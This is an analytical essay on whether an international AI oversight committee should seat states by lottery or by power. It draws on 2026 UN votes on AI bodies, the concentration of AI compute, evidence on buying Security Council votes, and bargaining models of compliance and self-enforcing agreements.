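# Random or power-weighted membership in international AI oversight committees, and whether bodies without leverage over great powers can last

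## What an AI oversight committee would decide, and who holds the power it must govern

An AI oversight committee is a body of states, or of people whom states appoint, with authority to permit, inspect or forbid AI development across borders. None exists as of December 2026. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Interest in the idea has grown since the heads of AI companies began to talk about slowing down. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called on developers to "pace the frontier" by holding back development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have backed the idea but have not helped work out the details.

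A committee that can order a halt to AI training will eventually have to give that order to the United States or China. Who sits on the committee, how they are chosen and how their votes are weighted may determine whether the order is obeyed.

### Permits, inspections and limits

Developers make a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current ability, in a training run. For weeks or months, many thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. These chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Regulators like compute because they can count it. A large data centre stays in one place and draws as much electricity as a town, so it is easier to track than code, which can be copied easily, or ideas, which move with people.

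Regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" from 10^25. If a committee required a permit for any run above 10^26, a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and busy 40% of the time, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold in about 29 days. An inspector would want to know how many chips the site holds and how long they have worked on one job. The second is harder to establish, because from outside, a data centre that trains a model looks much like one that answers users' questions.

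The committee would rule on applications to start a run, requests to stop one that is under way, and disputes over whether inspectors may enter a site, and it would occasionally vote to move the limit. It would rely on governments to carry out each decision. To stop a run at a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, for example, the committee would have to tell the government, which would tell the company, which would stop the job. Every step after the first would happen inside the state that the committee wants to restrain.

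A government can ignore an advisory body's findings without breaking any obligation. A binding order creates a legal duty to comply, which a state can then openly defy. Whether the state complies depends partly on leverage, the ability to make defiance worse for a state than obedience. It also depends on the state's outside option, meaning what the state gets if it leaves the agreement or ignores it. The better the outside option, the more the state can demand in negotiations. A great power is a state strong enough to defy most others and withstand the consequences, which in frontier AI means mainly the United States and China.

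No world police force can make great powers keep an agreement, so any agreement that binds them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. An institution is stable if its members continue to obey, fund and belong to it even when it rules against them. That last condition is the hardest to meet, because almost any committee looks stable until it rules against a powerful member.

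### Who gets a seat

The simplest rule is to give every state a seat, as in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. But 193 delegations are too many to judge a training run in the week before it starts, so most designs use a smaller body. The members can elect some states to it for fixed terms, as the Assembly elects ten of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council. They can also choose states by lottery, which political theorists call sortition, so that Tuvalu has the same chance of a seat as India. A lottery is hard to rig, and being chosen doesn't imply that a state has special merit or status.

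Power-weighted membership covers any rule that gives stronger states more seats, more votes or a veto, which is the right to block a decision alone. The Security Council's five permanent seats carry a veto, and the United States and China hold two of them. The International Monetary Fund gives some members more votes than others. The United States has about 16.5% of the total, enough to block the largest decisions alone because they need 85%.

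That last example shows why a member's voting weight (its share of the votes) is a poor guide to its voting power (how often its vote decides the outcome). Suppose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 51. Any two members can pass a decision together, but none can pass one alone, so the member with 2 votes decides the outcome as often as each of the others.

The argument against a randomly drawn committee is that a small draw from 193 states will usually seat members with no leverage over the United States or China, so a great power that dislikes an order can ignore it with few consequences. On this view, seats and votes must follow bargaining power, or the committee will fail the first time it gives an important order.

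### Where the compute is

The strength of that argument depends on how unevenly states hold what the committee would govern, and they hold it very unevenly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers several hundred large AI computing clusters. As of March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. The sample represents perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's total, and China's share is less certain than the American share because Chinese owners publish less. In the same year, University of Oxford researchers found data centres specialised for AI in 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the centres that other organisations rent for AI work.

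The countries with the most AI chips also produce the most leading models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from all of Europe. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese laboratories are some months behind, but they lead among models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone may download. Computing capacity has grown rapidly since the 2025 counts, so each country's exact share will have changed, but the United States almost certainly still ranks first and China second.

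What a committee could do also depends on chip suppliers and private companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is a great power, but both great powers need what they make. Taiwan is also not a member of the UN, so a draw from UN members could never seat it. Private companies, rather than ministries, own most frontier AI. Nighat Dad, a lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and with the few governments that host them. In her account, the rest of the world can try to avoid being merely the track that the race runs on.

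### The UN's scientific panel

The institutions that exist in late 2026 have mostly formed around the UN General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can set the UN's budget and admit members, but on almost everything else it can only recommend. It cannot give a subsidiary body a power over states that it lacks itself. The Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto, can issue binding decisions.

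In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their governments. Its job is to publish an annual report that summarizes existing research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. It has no right to enter a laboratory, demand a company's data or stop a training run.

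The UN chose these experts by review and vote, not by lot. According to Particle News' *UN General Assembly appoints 40 member scientific panel on AI*, two UN agencies (the telecommunication union ITU and the cultural agency UNESCO) and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended 40, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. The United Nations' press account, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The remaining 72 of the 193 members did not vote. China and Russia voted for the list, as the Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The experts' terms run from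 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

The vote was held only because the United States asked for it. Its representative called the Panel and its sister body a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel only summarises research, so the United States would presumably object more strongly to a committee that could close an American data centre.

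Under one state, one vote, the United States lost by 115 votes despite having most of the world's counted AI compute. The defeat had no consequences, because the Panel needs nothing from the United States except that Americans read its reports. The 117 votes therefore don't measure what the Assembly could make the United States do.

Washington has not always taken this line. The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 other states backed and which passed without a vote in March 2024, as Global Issues reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). In 2025, under the next administration, the United States voted against two resolutions on military uses of AI, one of them similar to a text it had supported the year before. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use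 of AI* reports that the United States explained the first of these votes by saying the text risked a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted no. The current American government therefore does resist a body that can give orders, but a later government could change that policy.

### The Global Dialogue and the vote of November 2026

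The second of the Assembly's two creations, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a conference that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, over 60 ministers. The conference produced an 18-page summary, which the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released in September. Because it is a chairs' summary, it does not commit even the states that attended.

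The Dialogue's next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University, argues that the Dialogue has legitimacy because every country may attend on formally equal terms, but that it struggles to get past the lowest common denominator for the same reason. Tony Oweke, who helped to secure both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that member states can review them only in 2027 or 2028, and that a review might give them "more teeth". Even then, their work would be on norms and principles. He said that any role beyond blunt discussion would require convincing the US government and its allies to support the UN, "an extremely uphill task".

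States can bring new AI resolutions to the Assembly at any time, and Russia did so in November 2026. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored its draft, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. The draft reviews the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue, expresses support for both, and leaves out military AI. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, adds that under the draft the Assembly would affirm the UN's central coordinating role in discussing AI and stress technology transfer and "digital sovereignty".

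The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and in which every member state has a vote, approved the draft by 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the two Russian outlets report 42. The higher figure is probably right, because it brings the total to 183 states, the same as in another vote at that meeting. On either count, more states opposed the draft or abstained than supported it.

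The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, and EconoTimes' wording places it among the 57. EconoTimes, РАПСИ and Коммерсантъ do not report how China voted. The headline *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) might suggest that China voted yes, but the article's evidence is a Chinese policy document from October that favours rules centred on the UN, not a record of the vote. A yes vote would fit that document and China's support for the Panel in February, but it remains an inference.

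Mills also calls the vote the deepest institutional split on AI that the UN has recorded. That may be true by the numbers, but the 57 were not all voting against a UN role in AI, and much of the dispute was about who had written the text and how. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The European Union, which had welcomed the Panel in February, protested in November that Russia's text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to steer a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

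The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December. Even if it passes, it will still be a recommendation about a panel that issues reports and a conference held for discussion.

### China's organisation and the US-China dialogue

China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in Shanghai in July 2025, with that city as the likely seat. Mills describes it as a platform for coordinating policy and building up the abilities of poorer countries, particularly in the Global South. A Chinese action plan alongside it offers those countries training and technical resources. States would join to receive this kind of help, and membership would not oblige any of them, least of all China, to stop a training run. The organisation might in time give China influence over countries that depend on its models and training, since they would have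 something to lose by quarrelling with it. But it would not give those countries leverage over China as the host, which is the harder problem for an oversight committee.

Unlike the UN's arrangement, the talks between Washington and Beijing include only the two great powers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the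 two sides had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

A dialogue between two powers has no votes to weight. Either side can refuse anything, so the dialogue cannot issue orders, only produce promises that each side keeps for its own reasons. By the power-weighting argument, it has the right members for a forum on restraint, but so far it has had almost no content. It also excludes the other 191 UN members, who learn the outcome from news reports.

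Some of those members have asked for stronger oversight. Mills reports that in September 2026 Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration at the UN that called for mandatory tests of frontier AI systems before release and raised the possibility of a new oversight body modelled on the IAEA. Of the proposals under discussion in late 2026, this comes closest to a committee that could give orders. The United States, China and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration.

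## Drawing the committee at random from UN members

Suppose the states that raised the idea of a new oversight body in September 2026 got one, and filled its 15 seats by lottery. Each of the UN's 193 members would have an equal chance of being drawn, members would serve for two years, and eight votes would be enough to stop a training run. This design has no well-known sponsor in AI policy, but no membership rule takes less account of power, so the argument for power-weighting should be strongest here.

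The nearest published objection concerns a different plan. *AI 2040*, a scenario released in 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. A consortium of governments would rule on dangerous training methods. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critic on the web forum LessWrong complained that the scenario leaves these rulings to "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" and gives no procedure for reaching them. If only the United States and China vote, they have no way to settle a disagreement. Adding other countries would give those countries the deciding vote, which the critic doubted either power would accept. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one.

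Under a lottery, the United States and China would give up the tiebreaking power without knowing who would get it. That might deter them, but it might also suit them better than an election if each expects the other to fill an elected committee with its allies.

### Fifteen seats from 193 states

If 15 committee members are drawn at random from the UN's 193 member states, the United States and Nauru each have a 7.8% chance of a seat. The chance that the United States and China both sit is 0.57% (15/193 × 14/192), or about one draw in 176. The chance that neither sits is 85% (178/193 × 177/192), and the chance that none of the five permanent members of the Security Council sits is 66%.

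In the remaining draws, about 14%, exactly one of the two great powers has a seat. These may be the most awkward, because that power could vote on rulings about its rival's data centres.

With a new draw every two years, the United States would serve about once every 26 years, and the two powers would serve together about once every 350 years. The committee would need 97 seats for the United States to have an even chance of being drawn, and 137 for both powers to have an even chance of being drawn together.

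On average, the 15 members would have 7.8% of the population of all UN states and 7.8% of their combined GDP, because every state is equally likely to be drawn. A few large states raise these averages. The United States produces roughly 26% of world GDP and China 17%, and in the 85% of draws that include neither, the expected share of GDP falls to about 4.5%. In draws without India and China, the expected share of population is about 5%. Computing power is even more concentrated. On the 2025 counts, if a committee included neither the United States nor China, its members would on average host less than 1% of the world's counted AI compute.

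Smaller states that supply the chip industry also have leverage, but only 22% of draws would include at least one of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Schwartzberg (2004), who wanted to reform the UN's voting system, argued that the General Assembly can only make recommendations because one vote per nation bears no relation to the distribution of power among nations. A lottery with one ticket per nation would also ignore differences in power. If he is right, governments would have to trust 15 randomly chosen states with an authority they have never given to all 193 together.

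However, the members' own strength matters most if they have to enforce their orders by themselves. If all parties to the treaty had promised in advance to cut off chips to any state that defied the committee, an order from Nauru, Chad and 13 others would carry the leverage of every party that kept the promise. The composition figures show that the committee would be weak on its own, but they do not show how strong the states backing it would be.

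A random committee of 15 can also reach a different decision from the full membership. In the committee vote of November 2026 on Russia's AI resolution, 79 states voted yes and 57 voted no. If 15 of the 193 members had been drawn by lot to decide the question, and every government had voted the same way, opponents would have outnumbered supporters in roughly a quarter of draws. A government that loses such a vote can say, with some justification, that it lost by chance. Requiring eleven or twelve votes out of 15 to order a data centre closed would weaken that complaint, but the committee would then give fewer orders.

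### What a lottery is good for

The theory of sortition, or selection by lottery, was developed with citizens in mind. According to Wikipedia's *Sortition*, the two standard claims for it are that everyone who is competent and interested has an equal chance of office, and that factions weaken because promises can't win anyone a place. Peter Stone, in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), argues that a lottery keeps reasons out of a choice, which is an advantage when those reasons are likely to be bad. Oliver Dowlen, in *The Political Potential of Sortition* (2008), calls the draw a "blind break", a step that involves no human judgement and that no faction can therefore steer.

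Alexander Guerrero's essay *Against Elections* (2014) is the most practical of the three. He would replace an elected legislature with chambers of about 300 randomly chosen citizens, each dealing with one subject. His main worry is capture, when the interests a body should regulate come to control it. Wealthy interests can pick promising candidates, pay for their campaigns and ask for favors after the election. They can't do that with a lottery, because nobody knows in advance who will be chosen.

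Capture is a current concern in AI policy. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one commenter asked which person or committee would set the limits on AI, and what would stop them from creating artificial scarcity for their own profit. A lottery answers the first question fairly well, because nobody could arrange to be chosen.

The argument about campaigning carries over almost completely from citizens to states, because a lottery would make it pointless for states to spend money on winning a seat. To win one of the ten elected seats on the Security Council, a state needs a nomination from its regional group and then two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, describe expensive campaigns for these seats and very uneven results. Between 1946 and 2001, Japan and Brazil each served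 for 16 years, Paraguay served for two, and Laos never served. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states that give more foreign aid are more likely to be elected.

The equality of a citizen lottery carries over less well to a lottery among states. Giving every state the same chance ignores how many people live in each one. This is fair between governments, which diplomats often care about, but citizen lotteries are attractive because they treat individual people equally.

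Drawing from UN members also gives less protection against capture, because the pool is so small. A lobbyist can't befriend every adult in a country on the chance that 300 of them will win seats, but foreign ministries already cultivate relationships with the 193 member governments. A state that relies on American troops or Chinese loans before the draw will still rely on them afterward.

### Buying members after the draw

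A great power that can't choose the members can still pay them. Kuziemko and Werker looked for such payments in US aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, and in UN aid from 1960. They compared each country's aid in its years on the Security Council with its aid in other years, allowing for trends common to all countries or to a region. When a country joined the Council, its US aid rose by 59% and its UN aid by 8%.

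Those averages are weak evidence, because the American figure narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the UN figure falls well short of it. The timing of the aid is better evidence. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the years with the fewest mentions, but nearly 170% more in the years with the most. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of service and roughly returned to its old level in the two years after the term ended. If membership had simply drawn attention to a poor country's needs, the extra money should have lasted longer.

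The comparison between quiet and busy years is relevant to lotteries because chance largely decides which countries serve in busy years. Governments start campaigning for seats years ahead and can't foresee the crises of their term. Cameroon and Angola, for instance, could not have known that they would be members when the United States was seeking votes for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Luck determined whose vote was valuable, much as it would on a randomly chosen committee, and over the period of the study the extra aid went to whichever countries were members at the time.

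The United States has also used penalties, as when it cut aid to Yemen, then a Council member, for refusing to vote for the use of force against Iraq before the first Gulf War. It can also act through other organisations. In the Council's busy years, members' aid from the UN children's agency UNICEF, whose directors have all been American since 1947, rose by 63%. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a later study that uses Council voting records from 1960 to 2015, proposes that a major power pays directly when its own public approves of the recipient, and works through a body such as the International Monetary Fund when the public would object.

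Kuziemko and Werker found a pattern of payments that is hard to explain if the donor expected nothing in return. They never observed a vote changing, because nobody can know how a country would have voted without the money, and states often settle the outcome before a resolution reaches a vote.

Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker estimate that in a busy year a typical elected member of the Security Council received an extra $45 million in aid from the United States, in 1990s dollars. At that rate, buying eight votes, a majority on a 15-seat AI committee, would cost $360 million a year. That is roughly $750 million in 2026 prices, much less than the cost of one large AI data centre. The true price would probably be higher, because each committee member would have more voting power than an elected member of the Security Council. Barry O'Neill calculated in 1996 that an elected member has less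 than 0.2% of the Council's voting power, because five other members hold vetoes. On a 15-seat committee without vetoes, each member would have 6.7%, more than thirty times as much. Two rich bidders on opposite sides would push the price up further.

A committee could shorten the time available for bribery by drawing a new panel for each case, as the World Trade Organization did when it used an unpredictable rotation to pick the judges for each appeal. This would help against slow methods of influence, such as aid budgets. It would do less against fast ones, such as a phone call from a president, and American administrations have funds that they can redirect at short notice. Governments on the panel also couldn't be isolated from outside pressure until they reached a decision, as jurors can be.

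### Changing the odds

The simplest change to the lottery would be to draw seats by region. The UN sorts its members into five regional groups for elections, and a plain draw of 15 would leave Eastern Europe without a seat about one time in seven. Drawing three seats from each group would guarantee Eastern Europe representation but do little to solve the problem of the great powers. The United States, in a Western group of 29, would have a 10.3% chance of a seat, and China, in an Asia-Pacific group of 54, would have a 5.6% chance. The chance that both sit would be 3/29 × 3/54, or 0.57%, the same as in a plain draw.

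Other versions of the lottery give some states a higher chance of being drawn. The assumption in the table is that population or compute determines a state's chance in each of 15 separate draws, so one state can win several seats.

| How the 15 seats are filled | United States sits | China sits | Both sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket per state | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.57% |
| Three seats per region | 10.3% | 5.6% | 0.57% |
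| Tickets by population | 47% | 94% | 44% |
| Tickets by AI compute (2025 counts) | almost 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Two guaranteed seats, 13 by lottery | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Allocating lottery tickets by population comes closest to treating people equally. India and China would together average about five of the 15 seats, while the United States would have none in more than half of draws. The US Senate seems very unlikely to ratify such an arrangement.

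Allocating tickets by compute fails in the opposite direction. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk describes the concentration of AI computing power and leading AI companies in the United States and China as close to a veto, though nobody calls it one. A compute-weighted draw would go further. With about 75% of the tickets, the United States would expect 11 of the 15 seats and would win a majority of at least eight in 98% of draws. China, with 15%, would be joining a committee that its rival almost always controlled. A limit of one seat per state would prevent this, but both powers would nearly always take one seat each, so the lottery would in practice decide only the other 13.

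A simpler option would be to give the two powers permanent seats and draw the remaining 13 members from the other 191 states. Neither power could complain that the committee had ruled in its absence. Both would hear the evidence, could argue their case, and would see how the other voted. But the other 13 members could outvote the two powers when they agreed and would decide the outcome when they disagreed. The LessWrong critic thought neither power would accept this.

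The designers could answer that with a second chamber. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists "cameralism" as an option, which means grouping states with similar interests into separate bodies that must each approve a decision. One chamber might consist of randomly chosen states and the other of the United States and China. But if the second chamber had to be unanimous, each power could block any order against itself. The lottery would then restrain the two powers only when they wanted to do something together that the rest of the world opposed. That would benefit the other 191 states, but it could not halt an American training run that the American government wanted to continue.

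### Drawing people instead of states

Most published proposals for lotteries in world politics would select individuals rather than states. *Making International Organizations More Democratic* (Stutzer and Frey, 2005) responds to the complaint that international organisations lack democratic legitimacy. It proposes giving all citizens of member countries the right to take part through initiatives, referendums and recalls, and having a randomly selected group exercise those rights to keep costs down. More recently, Democracy Without Borders and Democracy International proposed a permanent UN mechanism to convene assemblies of randomly selected people from across the world, as Democracy Without Borders reports in *Global Citizens' Assemblies should help revive the UN*.

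The one serious trial has been the Global Assembly in 2021, whose organisers used a lottery weighted by population density to pick 100 places around the world. Local groups recruited candidates near each place, and a second draw selected 100 members who together resembled the world's population in age, sex and education. They met online for several weeks and sent the UN summit in Glasgow a declaration on climate policy that governments were free to ignore.

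Drawing individuals at random in proportion to population avoids a problem with a lottery of states, which can easily leave out major powers. A committee of 100 people would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States, and the chance of having no Americans would be between 1 and 2%. Foreign aid would also be less useful for bribing individuals than states. But governments can threaten members or their families, and authoritarian governments can decide which of their citizens may take part. The American members also couldn't make commitments on behalf of the US government.

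Citizen lotteries have had their clearest successes inside states. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Lotteries instead of elections not so arbitrary*, Irish assemblies formed in 2013 and 2016 backed same-sex marriage and legal abortion, and voters then approved the changes in referendums by 62% and 66%. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community later voted unanimously to create a permanent council of 24 randomly selected citizens. In both places, an existing government had agreed to take the results seriously and could carry them out, support that an international jury would have to find elsewhere.

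A lottery could also be used to choose a committee of experts, although the UN didn't use one for its scientific panel on AI. While the UN was designing the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended open nominations, a list drawn up by the Secretary-General, and experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The UN could instead have screened its roughly 2,600 candidates for competence, then picked 40 at random from those who passed. That would have taken the final choice away from the Secretary-General and made it harder to accuse him of favouritism. It probably wouldn't have won over the United States, which objected to the panel's mandate and would have done so whoever the members were.

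## When a great power obeys an order

How much it matters that a random draw usually leaves out both great powers depends on why a great power would ever obey an order it dislikes. Set out in steps, the case for power-weighted membership runs like this:

1. An oversight committee will sooner or later order the United States or China to stop something it values highly.
2. No authority above states can compel either of them, so each will obey only if defiance would cost it more than obedience.
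3. Other states would have to impose that cost, and few of them can impose a large one.
4. A small random draw will usually contain none of those few.
5. A great power will therefore ignore the first order that really hurts, and after that nobody else has much reason to obey.
6. So seats and votes must follow bargaining power.

The claim about the draw is arithmetically correct, but the rest is open to dispute. Some lawyers doubt that states weigh costs and benefits each time they decide whether to keep a treaty. It is also far from obvious that the states on the committee have to do the punishing themselves.

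### The condition for obedience

The argument treats obedience as a comparison of costs. A state obeys an order if

C ≤ pD + V + R

Here C is what the state loses by obeying. p is the chance that others would punish it for disobeying and D is the damage they would do, so pD is the expected punishment. V is the value of the cooperation it would lose by disobeying, such as a rival's restraint or access to inspection reports. R is the harm to its reputation, mainly worse terms from governments that no longer trust its word.

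The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom set the same kind of test for a punishment in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). It must hurt the offender at least as much as the offender gains by cheating, regardless of how much the victims were harmed or whether the punishment is fair. If a forbidden training run is worth $100 billion to a country, a $10 billion penalty wouldn't deter it, even if the run harmed everyone else by only $5 billion.

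V and R belong in the comparison even on a realist view, which explains what states do mainly by power and self-interest. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) observe that modern realists count reciprocity and reputation among a state's interests. They add that this makes the theory hard to test. After the fact, one can always find some interest that explains why a government kept or broke its word. The condition is therefore useful only if the four terms are estimated before the decision.

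A second condition applies to the punishers, who lose trade and may face retaliation. A state will punish only if it would lose no more by punishing than by letting the matter pass. If it would lose more, the great power can work that out, and p falls towards zero however large D is.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, since a country that expects a penalty for cheating can stay out. Trade restrictions might enforce both, but he warns that restrictions strong enough to work may not be credible.

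### One order with two sets of backers

Suppose the committee, made up of fifteen small states, orders the United States to halt a training run, and obeying would cost the country $100 billion through lost revenue and a weaker competitive position. In the first case no other country backs the order, and in the second China has announced that it will. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars.

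| | Fifteen small states alone | The same fifteen, backed by China |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if others punish (D) | 20 | 100 |
| Chance that they punish (p) | 25% | 60% |
| Expected punishment (pD) | 5 | 60 |
| Lost cooperation (V) | 15 | 40 |
| Lost reputation (R) | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost of defiance | 30 | 110 |
| Cost of obeying (C) | 100 | 100 |

The United States obeys the small states only when China backs them. Without China, its loss from defiance would rise only to 45 even if the small states were certain to punish it. With China's backing, the outcome is close, because the United States would still defy the order if it put the chance of punishment below 50%.

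The 25% is probably too high. If one of the fifteen would lose $1 billion in trade and aid by cutting off American firms, but only $200 million from the breach itself, it will let the breach pass and hope the others act. But if punishing the breach would cost China $50 billion and an unanswered American lead would cost it $80 billion, China will prefer to punish.

A halt that applied to both powers would change C, but not always in the helpful direction. A verified pause in China makes it easier for Washington to obey if it mainly fears falling behind, but makes defiance more tempting if it mainly hopes to get ahead. Governments may not know which motive is stronger in their rival, or even in themselves.

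### Bargaining with an outside option

States have to agree to set up a committee before it can order anything. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash published the standard account of how parties divide the gains from an agreement when each can reject it.

Imagine three states that can share 100 if they cooperate. Alone, they would get 40, 30 and 5. Those are their outside options, and they add up to 75, so cooperation creates a surplus of 25. Nash's solution picks the division that makes the product of the three gains as large as possible:

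(x − 40)(y − 30)(z − 5), where x + y + z = 100

The product of several numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. Each state therefore gains 8.3, and the three end up with 48.3, 38.3 and 13.3.

Suppose the rules prescribe equal thirds. The strongest state would get 33.3, less than the 40 it can have alone, so it leaves. The middle state would have accepted 33.3, since it can have only 30 alone. But if the two remaining states can produce only 50 together, an equal split gives the middle state 25, so it leaves too. The weakest state is left with 5, less than the 13.3 it would have had under the unequal division, so the equal rule has hurt the state it was meant to favour.

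The same arithmetic gives states a reason to build up before they negotiate. If the strongest state raises its outside option from 40 to 49, its share rises to 54.3 and the other two fall to 35.3 and 10.3. Each extra unit of outside option adds two thirds of a unit to that state's share and takes a third of a unit from each of the others. A government that expects talks on AI limits might therefore rush to build data centres, even if it sincerely wants the limits.

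This supports part of the case for power-weighting. An agreement that gives a great power less than it can get alone won't hold. But Nash's solution divides benefits, and votes are only one way to deliver them. A great power could accept one vote among fifteen and take its larger share as looser limits or a right to leave at short notice. The other fourteen members could later vote to tighten the limits, however. A strong state may therefore want votes mostly to protect the rest of the bargain, which seems a better reason for power-weighting than any claim that strong states deserve more say.

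### Outside options in the Security Council

A strong outside option can also change what a committee decides, even when the formal votes stay the same. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) modelled a superpower that bargains with other veto-holding states but can also act without them, alone or with an ally. He showed that this ability lets the superpower reach agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though these are usually not its favourite outcome.

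In a simplified example, the possible policies lie on a scale from 0 to 10. The current policy is 0, the superpower wants 10 and a veto-holder wants 2. If the superpower can't act alone, the veto-holder will accept nothing above 4, because anything higher is further from 2 than the current policy is. Now suppose the superpower can impose 10 by itself, but considers the drawbacks of doing so as bad as moving four points away from its goal. Acting alone is then worth the same to it as an agreement at 6. The veto-holder prefers any agreement below 10 to having 10 imposed on it, so the two will settle between 6 and 10, even though nobody's voting rights have changed.

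If the veto-holder thinks the superpower is bluffing and would never accept the burden of acting alone, it will hold out for 4. The superpower then acts alone, and both do worse than they would have done at 7. In Voeten's model, doubt about the outside option can lead to this kind of unilateral action, which everyone would rather have avoided.

A great power could ignore an AI committee's order and go on training its models. Fifteen delegates who knew that the United States might do this would probably soften their order until it was just acceptable. An observer would then see the United States obey and might conclude that the committee was strong. Membership still matters, because delegates have to judge how much a great power would tolerate. Delegates from small foreign ministries, newly drawn by lot, could overestimate or underestimate this. A great power's own delegate would know more,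 but would have a strong incentive to exaggerate that country's objections.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

An agreement is self-enforcing if no party gains by cheating or leaving, given how the others would respond. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) studies such agreements in two models. In one, countries decide whether to join, and the model solves for the agreement's terms and non-members' response at the same time. The other is a repeated game in which the agreement must be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that after a breach, the injured countries must not be tempted to skip the punishment and resume cooperation. This is a stricter form of the second condition for obedience. In both models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

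Suppose, for example, that a country loses 10 units of benefit by restraining itself, and that each country's restraint gives 3 units to every country, including itself. Four countries can keep an agreement, because each gains 12 and loses 10, for a net gain of 2. If one of them left, the other three would each gain 9 and lose 10, so they would abandon restraint and the deserter would end with nothing. But if one of five countries leaves, the other four will still find restraint worthwhile. The deserter then gains 12 and loses nothing, compared with a net gain of 5 if it had stayed. So it leaves, and the agreement shrinks to four.

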